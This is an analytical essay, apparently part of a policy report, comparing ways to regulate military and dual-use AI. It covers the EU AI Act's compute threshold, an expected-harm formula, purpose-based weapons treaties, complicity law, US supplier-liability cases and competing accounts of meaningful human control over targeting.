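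These votes complicate the claim that a narrow scope is easier to agree on. The resolution on military AI won more support than the one on autonomous weapons in both years, with 167 votes in favour compared with 164 in 2025, and 171 compared with 163 in 2026. However, states that voted for the military AI resolution agreed only to talk, while the 2025 weapons resolution urged work on an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that many of the conversations in 2025 were still about agreeing on terms and identifying concerns. A large majority for discussion is weak evidence that the same states would accept limits on their planning software.

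### The European Union's class of models with systemic risk

The European Union has put a version of this idea into binding law for civilian AI. Its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act creates a special class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. It enters the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act describes systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that can spread through the products built on these models, with serious effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

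Because capabilities are hard to define, the Act also has a numerical test. It presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁵, operations, which is just above the threshold.

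The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, based on factors such as its benchmark performance, autonomy and number of users. Developers of models in the class must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

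The duties apply regardless of what the developer intends the model to do, so the developer of a model sold only as an office assistant would still have to meet them. The Act's preamble gives lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one example of the risk. The legislators thus wrote the enabling view into law, but they avoided much of its uncertainty, because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins and an official can check the figure against hardware records.

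The weakness of a computation threshold is that computation is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that it would once have caught. The Commission may revise the figure for this reason. A biological design tool, a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules, may use far less computation than a chatbot and be much better at that one task. It may also not count as general-purpose. AI laboratories have tried to address the risk more directly by setting thresholds for dangerous biological abilities, and governments have intervened at an earlier stage by controlling exports of chips and model weights.

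The European threshold is a rough test, and the obligations it triggers are suitably limited. A developer whose model crosses it must investigate the model and manage any risks it finds, but may still sell the model. If the threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra testing, which is much easier to defend than a ban would be.

### Added harm as a formula

Computation interests defenders of this view only as a sign of possible harm. Their underlying reasoning fits into a short formula:

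**added expected harm = attempts × increase in chance of success × severity**

"Attempts" is the number of times people try to cause the harm. The increase in the chance of success is their chance with the system minus their chance without it. Severity is the harm a successful attempt does, measured here in deaths.

Suppose two tools are each used in one attempted attack. The first raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for an attack that would kill a million people, which adds 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths. The second raises the chance of success from 20% to 60% for an attack that would kill ten people, which adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 expected deaths.

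The second tool triples the success rate, which anyone would notice. The first fails 998 times in 1,000 and could look useless in a demonstration, but it adds 250 times as much expected harm per attempt. For the two to add the same total expected harm, people would have to use the second tool in 250 attacks for every one attempted with the first. That could happen, because people attempt small attacks far more often than catastrophic ones, so a regulator must also consider the number of attempts.

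A tool can also increase the number of attempts by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried. The regulator should then subtract the total harm expected without the tool from the total expected with it. If the first tool turned one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success into three attempts with a 0.2% chance each, expected deaths would rise by 5,000, from 1,000 to 6,000.

The same subtraction helps with the dispute over target recommenders, where the harm may come from mistakes. Suppose, again hypothetically, that analysts working by hand propose 100 attacks, of which 10% hit the wrong people. With a recommender they propose 300, of which 6% hit the wrong people. The error rate has fallen by two-fifths, but wrongful attacks have risen from 10 to 18. A government could truthfully report that its software was more accurate even though, as Article 36 could point out, more civilians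 had died. A full comparison would also include any lives that the extra attacks saved, for example by ending the fighting sooner, but the formula has no term for benefits.

The formula also requires numbers that nobody has. To detect a rise from 20% to 60% in an experiment, researchers would need about 20 people in each of two groups, by the standard calculation for a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of finding the effect. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 in each group, and no one could let the participants carry out the attack. Researchers can only test parts of the task and estimate the rest. If the true increase in the million-death case were 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the result would be 100 deaths instead of 1,000. The formula is therefore least reliable for the catastrophes that contribute most to its results. It is better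 suited to showing which assumptions most affect a decision than to setting a precise legal limit.

### Electricity, search engines and the need for limits

Critics can object that almost everything enables harm. A bomb factory needs electricity, and a search engine can help someone find a recipe or a victim's address. Taken literally, a rule about enabling harm would cover most of the economy. It would also give officials wide discretion, since they could link nearly any product they disliked to a remote disaster by guessing at a small probability.

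Defenders of this approach need limits that exclude electricity but still cover the systems they worry about. A rule could consider only harms above a certain scale, such as attacks that could kill thousands, which would exclude most of the ordinary crimes that search engines assist. Past wars and epidemics allow rough estimates of scale, often good enough to distinguish ten deaths from a million, although estimates for unprecedented events depend on models. Severity alone does not exclude electricity, because a bioweapons laboratory needs it.

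A system's contribution to harm has to be compared with what the person would use instead. Compared with a world without power, even electricity makes a large contribution. Substitutes matter because an attacker refused by one search engine can use another, so restricting the first achieves little. For tasks that are safe to test, researchers can measure both the size of the contribution and the lack of substitutes by giving some participants the new tool and others the best existing alternatives. The result can go out of date within months when a rival releases something better. The regulator would also have to assess equally capable products together. If ten companies sell such models and the regulator assesses each one alone, each company can point to nine substitutes, and a regulator who accepts that argument ten times will regulate none of them.

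Specificity is the share of a tool's use that serves the harmful act. The share is tiny for electricity, while almost everything a target recommender produces concerns a possible attack, lawful or not. A company that runs a model on its own servers can estimate the share by sampling requests, but nobody can do this for a model that users have downloaded, and armies are unlikely to publish their logs. A low share can also mislead, because one dangerous answer in ten million may matter more than all the others. Specificity also depends on where the program runs, since the same scheduling code could serve only clinics in one place and only gun batteries in another.

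The last candidate is closeness to the act, or how much must still happen between the system's output and the harm. An inspector can count the remaining human decisions and trace the connections between machines. Blanchard and Bruun point to experimental programs in which decision support software connects to fire control and cues the weapon for its user, which leaves far less to happen before the harm than a printed list does. Counting steps is only a partial measure, because five hurried approvals may stop fewer mistakes than one careful review.

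Severity, contribution and substitutes affect the formula's result. Specificity and closeness instead affect whether regulating this particular tool is a sensible way to prevent the harm. Restricting a tool with many innocent uses burdens all its innocent users. When many steps remain between the tool and the harm, a government may be able to intervene at one of them in a less burdensome way.

A regulator also has to decide how to combine the five limits. If a system had to meet all of them, the rule would miss a general biology model, because most of its users are legitimate and a good deal of laboratory work separates its answers from an outbreak. If meeting any one were enough, the rule might cover electricity again. A more workable rule would let a very severe possible harm outweigh distance from that harm and a low share of harmful use. The European class tends toward this approach,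 since it covers general models with many innocent uses. The halt that Article 36 wants relies instead on closeness and specificity, so it can apply to a recommender without any estimate of how many deaths the program adds.

The ammunition scheduler does poorly on most of these tests. Staff can use older software and spreadsheets instead, and people must take several further steps before its output leads to an injury. The Army's experimental model forecast ammunition needs far more accurately than the existing system, but a regulator using the formula would need to know how many more attacks the model made possible and whom they hit.

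## The case for regulating purpose and conduct instead of systems

The case for regulating purpose and conduct is that the law should judge people by what they intend, know and do, and should mostly not regulate their tools. Even if a regulator cannot work out how many attacks were made possible by an AI system that schedules ammunition deliveries, it can still find out what the army did with the shells. If the army's gunners fired on a town to terrorise its residents, they committed a war crime, whether the deliveries were arranged by an AI system or by a clerk with a spreadsheet.

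Two armies could use the same target recommender in very different ways. One might use it to find rocket launchers and check each result against a map of hospitals, while the other might load the phone records of an ethnic minority and bomb the addresses it returns. Banor permitting the recommender would treat both armies alike. A rule about conduct can prohibit the second use and allow the first, and enforcing it depends on what people did instead of forecasts of what they might do.

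A rule about purpose and conduct also needs less rewriting when technology changes. The London policy institute Chatham House (2026) describes international criminal law as technology-neutral, so a crime is a crime "whether committed using a gun or a computer".

### Weapons treaties that ban by purpose

Rules about purpose can be strict. The treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons both rely on one, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. According to the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition, as quoted by the European research project ASSET, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to purify drinking water, but an army that loads chlorine into shells has made a chemical weapon.

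The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies a similar test to germs and toxins. States may hold them for protective or other peaceful purposes, in types and amounts that those purposes justify. The ICRC considers the ban on using biological weapons part of customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

Because neither definition depends on a list, a chemist cannot escape either one by inventing a new compound. Bertha (2023) found that the drafters of both treaties had considered the need to adapt to future science. The nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a chemical weapon even though its family, the Novichoks, was not yet on the chemical weapons treaty's lists of chemicals for special monitoring. A new toxin that someone designed with a biology model and made for an attack would also be a banned weapon.

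The reference to types and quantities lets inspectors judge purpose from what a laboratory holds. A laboratory that tests antidotes may need a few grams of a toxin, but if inspectors find barrels of it, antidote testing doesn't explain them, whatever the director says.

Copies of software don't reveal their purpose the way a stockpile of chemicals can. One copy of a biology model can serve a vaccine team or a poisoner, and a second copy costs almost nothing. An official could look at the type and number of questions people ask the model, but only if someone kept a record. The chemical and biological weapons treaties also apply their purpose test to toxic chemicals and harmful organisms, so they define a class by what a substance can do and then judge why someone has it. An AI law that copied them would still need to say which models belong in the class.

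### States that help others break the law

Much of the harm in question involves one party helping another to cause it, so a conduct rule has to define when helping is itself wrong. For states, the general rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. According to the text in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it.

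The Commission's commentary is more demanding than the article because it requires the helping state to have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. The help must have contributed significantly to the act, but it need not have been essential. A government that supplied a target recommender could not escape responsibility just by showing that the other army would have managed without it. Under the formula for added harm, by contrast, a good substitute reduces a tool's contribution.

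Lawyers disagree about whether a government must intend a violation to be responsible for assisting it, or only know that its help will contribute. Hill-Cawthorne (2021), in *GCIII Commentary*, argues that the difference may be small in practice. If a government is nearly certain that its help will lead to a violation and helps anyway, a court may infer that it intended the result. But a government that sees only a risk would not be responsible on this reading.

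Article 16 has other limits. Most lawyers think it covers only help to other states, so it would not apply to a government that gave targeting software to a rebel group. The International Court of Justice also refuses to decide a case if doing so would require it to rule on the conduct of a state that has not consented to the proceedings, so a victim might be unable to sue the helper there unless the attacker also consents.

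The Geneva Conventions may go further. Their common Article 1 obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and the ICRC reads this as covering other parties' conduct. On its reading, a state may not support a party it knows will use the support for violations, whatever the state's own purpose. It must also do what it reasonably can to prevent foreseeable violations, and the duty covers help to armed groups. According to the ILA Reporter, an Australian blog on international law, the ICRC's standard is an expectation of violations based on facts or past patterns. For arms transfers, according to Just Security, this means states must assess the likely use beforehand and refuse if there is a substantial or clear risk of violations.

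The duty also covers encouragement, which can include giving someone material close to advice. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had encouraged violations by giving the contra rebels in Nicaragua a manual on psychological operations. Like a list of proposed targets, the manual could cause harm only if someone acted on it. The Court considered whether unlawful acts by the manual's readers were likely or foreseeable.

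Some governments dispute the ICRC's wider reading, saying that the duty extends only to a state's own forces and the people under its authority. Hill-Cawthorne (2023), in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions*, finds that state practice overwhelmingly supports the wider reading, but that disagreement now appears greater than ever. The dispute matters greatly for support software, because the wider duty would apply to shared intelligence as well as to weapons and training.

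### Individuals who help to commit war crimes

Criminal courts try people rather than the products they supply. After the Second World War, a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz, where the SS used it to murder prisoners. The pesticide had an ordinary use in killing lice, and Tesch's guilt depended on his knowing what the SS was doing with it.

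The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires someone who aids or abets a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. This is a stricter test than that of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which generally required only knowledge that the help would assist the crime. A separate part of the ICC's statute covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and for them, knowing that the group intends to commit the crime can be enough.

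The ICC prosecutor's office issued a policy on 3 December 2025 on crimes that people commit or facilitate through computers, according to the American Society of International Law. GMA News quoted its promise to pursue "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". A software engineer could in principle be a facilitator, but the policy cannot lower the Rome Statute's standard for a defendant's mental state, and the ICC cannot try companies.

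### American cases on suppliers of general services

Companies face claims for money in national courts, and the US Supreme Court has ruled over four decades on when the maker of a widely used product is liable for what its customers do with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) traces the copyright cases. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for people who copied films with its Betamax video recorder, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because the company had taken active steps to encourage copying, such as advertising to users of Napster, a service known for pirated music.

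The Court was similarly cautious in a case about violence, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which it decided unanimously on 18 May 2023. An Islamic State (ISIS) gunman had killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, and the man's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law because ISIS had used their services to recruit and raise money. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court read aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

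The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains why the companies won. Their algorithms had recommended ISIS material to some users, but they also sorted everything else on the platforms, and the Court called this passive assistance. The family had to connect the companies to the nightclub attack, not just to ISIS. As Tomaszewski notes, the Court also accepted that a plaintiff who shows less assistance must show more knowledge, and vice versa.

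*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, is stricter still. Cox, an internet provider, kept serving customers after repeated notices that their accounts were downloading music illegally, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. All nine justices agreed to reverse the finding of liability. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. A plaintiff can show this intent by proving either that the provider induced the infringement or that it offered a service tailored to infringement.

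Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. According to the law firm Procopio, Sotomayor would have left room for liability for ordinary aiding and abetting, under which sufficiently specific knowledge can support an inference of intent. But another law firm, Crowell & Moring, quotes the conclusion that "mere indifference" is not enough.

Although these cases concern different statutes and none involves a weapon, they share a test. A supplier does not become responsible for every customer's wrongdoing by offering a general service to the public, but it may if it encourages the wrongdoing or tailors the service to it. The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do.

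A biology model that answers students' questions would easily pass this test. A target recommender looks tailored to harm, but most of the harm it contributes to may be lawful, since armies are allowed to attack military objectives. A court that followed *Cox* would ask whether the supplier had tailored the program to *unlawful* attacks. The recommender's specificity makes it an obvious candidate for regulation under the enabling view, but would matter much less to that court.

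In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on material support for designated terrorist groups even where the supporter meant to promote peaceful activities, reasoning that such help frees other resources for violence. The ban would cover giving a designated group supply-scheduling software for its food deliveries. This suggests that a conduct rule can cover indirect help if legislators focus on who receives it.

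### The claim that existing law is enough

New rules for AI may seem unnecessary if the law already judges people's conduct whatever tool they use. Russia made this argument about autonomous weapons in Geneva, and it could easily be extended to decision support. The ICC prosecutor's office took a similar view in its draft policy on computer-enabled crime, which found existing international law largely sufficient, according to a summary by the research library Altiorem.

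The United States has objected to the United Nations resolutions on military AI for a different reason. In 2025 it warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", as quoted by Klare. This objection concerns who would make the rules, and a government could hold it while also thinking the present rules are inadequate.

The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over its demand that AI companies permit all lawful purposes. A contract on those terms applies the conduct view, because the supplier gives up its own list of forbidden functions and only the law limits use. This is attractive on democratic grounds, since elected legislators rather than a software company decide what an army may do. But the supplier then depends on the customer's lawyers to say what is lawful, and it may never see the attacks its system contributes to.

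Humanitarian law covers military AI, but it may not cover enough. It requires a commander to verify a target but doesn't specify how often a software company must refresh its maps. Article 16 and the duty to ensure respect can apply to a supplying government, but only if that government has the degree of knowledge that each requires.

### One supplier, three states of knowledge

Suppose a company supplies a target recommender to a foreign army at war. The company's own government pays for the software as military aid and learns everything the company learns.

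At first, the engineers and the government know only that armies sometimes break the law. Six months later, they receive credible reports that the army bombs homes on the program's lists without checking who is inside, but the engineers keep updating the program and the government keeps funding it. Then officers ask for a setting that ranks doctors who treat wounded enemy fighters. The engineers build it, the government approves the work, and the army kills some of the doctors.

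| Rule | General awareness | Credible reports of unlawful attacks | A setting built to find doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 (the government) | Not responsible | Disputed; responsible if it was nearly certain of further violations and intent can be inferred | Responsible |
| Duty to ensure respect, on the ICRC's reading (the government) | Must assess the risk before supplying | Must stop the support and try to prevent further attacks | In breach |
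| ICC statute (managers and engineers) | Not guilty | Probably not guilty of aiding and abetting; perhaps guilty of contributing to a group's crime | Probably guilty, if they acted to help the attacks |
| The test in *Cox*, by analogy (the company) | Not liable | Not liable for knowledge alone | Liable, because it tailored the product |

The rules mostly agree about the first and last situations but differ about the reports, which a supplier is more likely to receive than a written request to help kill doctors. *Taamneh* might help the victims at this stage, again only by analogy. The Transnational Litigation Blog observes that banks may know more about their customers than social media platforms know about their users, so a court could judge banks more harshly. A company that installs a recommender, trains its operators and sends regular updates resembles the bank, while a developer whose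 general-purpose model the army accessed through a reseller is more like the platform.

### Where conduct rules fall short

Liability usually comes after the harm. This is tolerable for a pirated song, but a court cannot reverse an epidemic, and the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak to prevent one. Suppose a company worth $10 billion sells a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion. Since a court cannot take more than the company has, the company's expected loss is at most 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $100 million on removing the risk, although removing it would prevent $10 billion in expected damage.

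Supporters can reply that conduct rules also work before any harm occurs. The weapons conventions ban making and stockpiling the weapons, so police need not wait for an attack. Export rules based on the buyer's intended use stop a sale before delivery. The threat of prison may also deter managers whose company could never pay the damages. These are good answers where someone already has a bad purpose that an official could discover. They do less about a careless company whose customers all seem honest, if one later turns out not to be.

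Intent is hard to prove even after a disaster. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 175 people, most of them children. Bo (2026) wrote in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that preliminary investigations pointed to outdated intelligence and a failure to verify the target. The building had been part of a military base more than ten years earlier. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but Bo argues that gross failures to verify can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires.

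Reporting suggested that human error was the key factor at Minab and that AI was unlikely to have been the primary cause. If officers had relied on a recommender, investigators might have struggled to learn why it proposed the school. But software could also help investigators by recording which data it used, how old the data were and who approved the result. Bo mentions tamper-resistant audit trails as one way to do this. The army would still control those records, so a conduct rule would need to require the army to keep them and show them to investigators.

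A test based on knowledge can also reward ignorance. If reports of abuse make a company liable, its lawyers may advise it not to collect them. *Cox* creates a slightly different problem, since a supplier can know a good deal about misuse and still avoid liability. Sotomayor warned that internet providers would have little reason to act against repeat offenders. Mann reports in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that the Court also counted Cox's efforts to discourage infringement in the company's favour. A maker of targeting software might therefore write "lawful use only" in its contract and not check how customers use the product.

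Courts have a partial remedy, because American law already treats people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This covers a manager who deletes a report unread, but not a company that never set up a way to receive reports. To cover that company, legislators would have to impose a duty to enquire, as the ICRC's reading does for arms transfers. Since they could not sensibly impose that duty on every seller of spreadsheets, they would have to name the products whose sellers must ask questions, which would again mean classifying systems by what they do or enable.

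Published models are the hardest case. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer sees no requests, receives few reports and cannot close an account. It may never have more than a general expectation that some user will do harm, and the court in *Cox* found that kind of knowledge insufficient.

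The users remain responsible for what they do, and supporters of this view can add that publishing a model is also conduct. A court could ask what the developer knew at release. If its own tests had shown that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, publishing it anyway might be reckless, even with no bad purpose. But this standard protects the public only if developers run such tests. A law requiring these tests would apply before any misuse and regardless of the developer's intent, and it would have to specify which models need testing.

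## Where human control must sit in a chain of decisions

Rules about conduct assume that someone made a choice for which a court can hold them responsible. An officer who approves a target within seconds, from a name and a score on a screen, has barely made a choice. Supporters of a fourth position want the law to protect the points where people decide, by giving them the information, time and authority to decide differently. On this view, it matters little whether a manufacturer calls its product a weapon, a planning aid or a database.

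A target recommender would then need strict rules because its output feeds directly into a decision to kill. An ammunition scheduler would need few rules, as long as the officer who approves a delivery isn't choosing what to attack. For a biology model, the decision worth protecting may be a DNA supplier's choice to fill or refuse an order. But supporters disagree about which decisions in a military chain need protection, and the disagreement stems from the phrase they share.

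### What Article 36 meant by "meaningful human control"

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people with enough understanding, time and authority determine the use of force. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the campaigners at Article 36 with putting this requirement at the centre of the debate.

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 responded in *Killer Robots* (2013) by drawing attention to a 2011 doctrine note from the same ministry. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and legal if the system assessed the law's principles properly. A promise of human control rules out very little on its own, because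 someone always sets some parameters of a mission.

Article 36 therefore also called for the operator and planners to know what is in the target area, why something has been identified as a target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The requirement to know why an object is on the target list also covers the person or program that suggested it. These requirements applied to each attack. One attack could include several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to make further attacks that each needed fresh thought.

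*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a briefing for diplomats that Article 36 published in November 2013, gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is part of the process but doesn't control it in any useful sense. The briefing also describes a kind of control that doesn't require a person at the final step. A sensor-fused shell searches an area for objects that match a profile, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus might match too, but if the area is small and the search short, the commander can find out beforehand what else is there. So from the start of the debate, control could lie in the final act or in limits that people set earlier.

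The phrase "meaningful human control" had become a major theme of the United Nations talks by May 2014 (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), before people agreed on what it meant. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, a speaker might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack.

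### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to work out what human control means when nobody directly triggers a machine's action. They began with the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go out and help an injured neighbour, and still not go. The behaviour comes from that person's mind but doesn't respond to their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for human control.

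Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, which they took from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns what would happen if things were different. Suppose a commander will not bomb a building with children inside. The system tracks that reason only if it would report children when they are present and none when they are absent, and if the attack would change accordingly.

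A good record is not enough to pass this test. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies well, but only because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a recommender that learned to recognise headquarters by the number of cars outside could be right for months and then propose a hospital as a target.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without bad intentions. The programmers know the machine's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training has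 led them to overestimate what the machine can do, so neither group meets both requirements.

The person who meets the condition can be far from the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insisted that a human must decide close to the time of each attack, while another scholar, Roorda, thought that following NATO's targeting procedures was enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a general would have to judge the software's resistance to tampering, the operators' training and the chance of switching the weapon off in time, among other things.

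Meeting both conditions doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander may know that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon then does what the commander intends and the commander is clearly responsible, so the attack is a crime even though it is under meaningful human control. The account addresses harm for which no one can be held responsible, and rules about conduct are still needed to cover deliberate crimes.

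### The pilot above the clouds

Merel Ekelhof studied the problem through military practice, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof described a planned F-16 raid on a military compound on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud.

Before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of harm to civilians, the recommended bombs, the aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to where the bomb can reach the compound, and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer indicates. The bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and never gathers intelligence about it or assesses whether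 the attack is legal.

This case involves no autonomous weapon, yet the pilot's role is uncomfortably close to that of the person with the fire button. The main difference is that the pilot knows from the briefing what the target is and has reasons to trust the briefing. On missions against targets that appear at short notice, pilots may not even know what the target is. If control lies only in the last human act, then either routine air raids lack human control or a very small act is enough to provide it.

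Ekelhof preferred to ask how the whole military organisation secures control over important decisions. These include setting objectives, approving targets, estimating civilian harm and choosing weapons. Different people make these decisions at different times, so in Ekelhof's view control is distributed across the targeting cycle. Ekelhof warned that a rule based on a mistaken picture of targeting could weaken the existing law.

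Others look for human control earlier in the chain. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* describes an imagined strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks only whether the operator was in control. The essay also points to the weapon's designers and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a contributor to the early papers on meaningful human control says the idea referred broadly to the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war and never entailed physical control of a weapon.

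### Certifying targets and weapons instead

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, called meaningful human control "possibly a red herring" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). A pilot who is under threat, short of time and flooded with information is often unreliable.

Cummings gave two examples. In 1994, American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the colleague beside him who was talking to the fighters did not know. One investigation found 130 contributing human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the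 Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, and the review process missed the mistake. People were in control of the missiles in the first case, and closer supervision of the bomb in flight would probably not have prevented the second.

Cummings would replace control with certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would use rigorous tests against international standards to certify that the weapon identifies and engages targets better than people would in similar circumstances. The United States would also stop indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents. In 2019 Cummings thought computer vision was far too unreliable to pass such a test for moving or unexpected targets, and conceded that engineers didn't know how to test these systems for every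 possible error. Deveraux (2026) found a gap in Pentagon policy on how troops should use autonomous weapons, and proposed a framework to fill it that also has certification as one of its main parts.

The embassy bombing shows a limit of certifying weapons. A perfectly certified weapon would have hit the embassy just as precisely. Only certification of the target could have prevented the strike, and the reviewers had in effect already certified the target. Cummings replies that accountability at that level is "quite clear", which seems optimistic when mapmakers, an intelligence agency and several reviewers all contributed to the mistake.

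### One strike and three possible errors

The proposals place human control at four points: the final attack, the nomination of targets, the design and approval of the system, and the pace and staffing of the organisation. A hypothetical strike makes them easier to compare.

An army wants to destroy a warehouse full of rockets. Its target recommender has found images of trucks unloading long tubes there and proposed the site. An analyst nominates it as a target, a commander approves the attack based on an estimate of two civilian deaths, and the following night a pilot drops a satellite-guided bomb.

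Three variations of this case each contain one error. In the first, the database has the wrong coordinates, which belong to a bakery two streets away. In the second, the tubes are drainpipes and the warehouse belongs to a builders' merchant. In the third, the warehouse does hold rockets, but forty people who fled fighting elsewhere are sleeping in the hall next door, and the estimate relied on last year's census.

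| Place for control | Wrong coordinates | Drainpipes taken for rockets | Families next door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final attack | Caught only if the pilot can see that the building doesn't fit its description | Probably missed | Caught if the pilot can see people and may call off the attack |
| Nomination of the target | Caught if the analyst uses a separate source | Caught if the analyst demands more evidence | Caught only if the families have already arrived and someone looks |
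| Design and approval of the system | Missed, though the software can flag old or conflicting entries | Caught if the testers try it on pipes | Missed, though reviewers can reject estimates based on an old census |
| Pace and staffing | Gives the analyst time to check | Gives the analyst time to check | Gives planners time to look again |

The pilot catches none of the errors through thick cloud, but with a clear sky and a camera may notice families who arrived that evening, after everyone else in the chain had finished work. This is a strong reason to keep someone near the end of the process who can cancel an attack, although that person would still miss the drainpipes, which are indoors.

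The analyst has more time and more sources, but a second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If the analyst checks the coordinates against a map that the army drew from the same database, any error in the database will appear in both.

Testing works best on errors that recur. A recommender that confuses drainpipes with rockets will do so at one building site after another, and a tester can discover this before anyone dies by showing it a few hundred pictures of pipes. Testing is less likely to catch a typing error in one entry among a million. Designers can make such an error easier to notice by displaying the source and age of each entry, but a person still has to check the entry.

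Pace and staffing determine whether anyone properly checks a proposed target. Six analysts who each work eight hours have 48 hours between them, so with 24 proposals a day they can spend two hours on each. If an AI recommender raises the number to 480, they have six minutes for each. If a proper check takes forty minutes, the analysts can check only 72 proposals, and the army must drop the other 408, hire more analysts or approve targets that nobody has checked. A rule that requires careful nomination of targets therefore achieves little unless it also limits the number of proposals or sets a minimum time for each.

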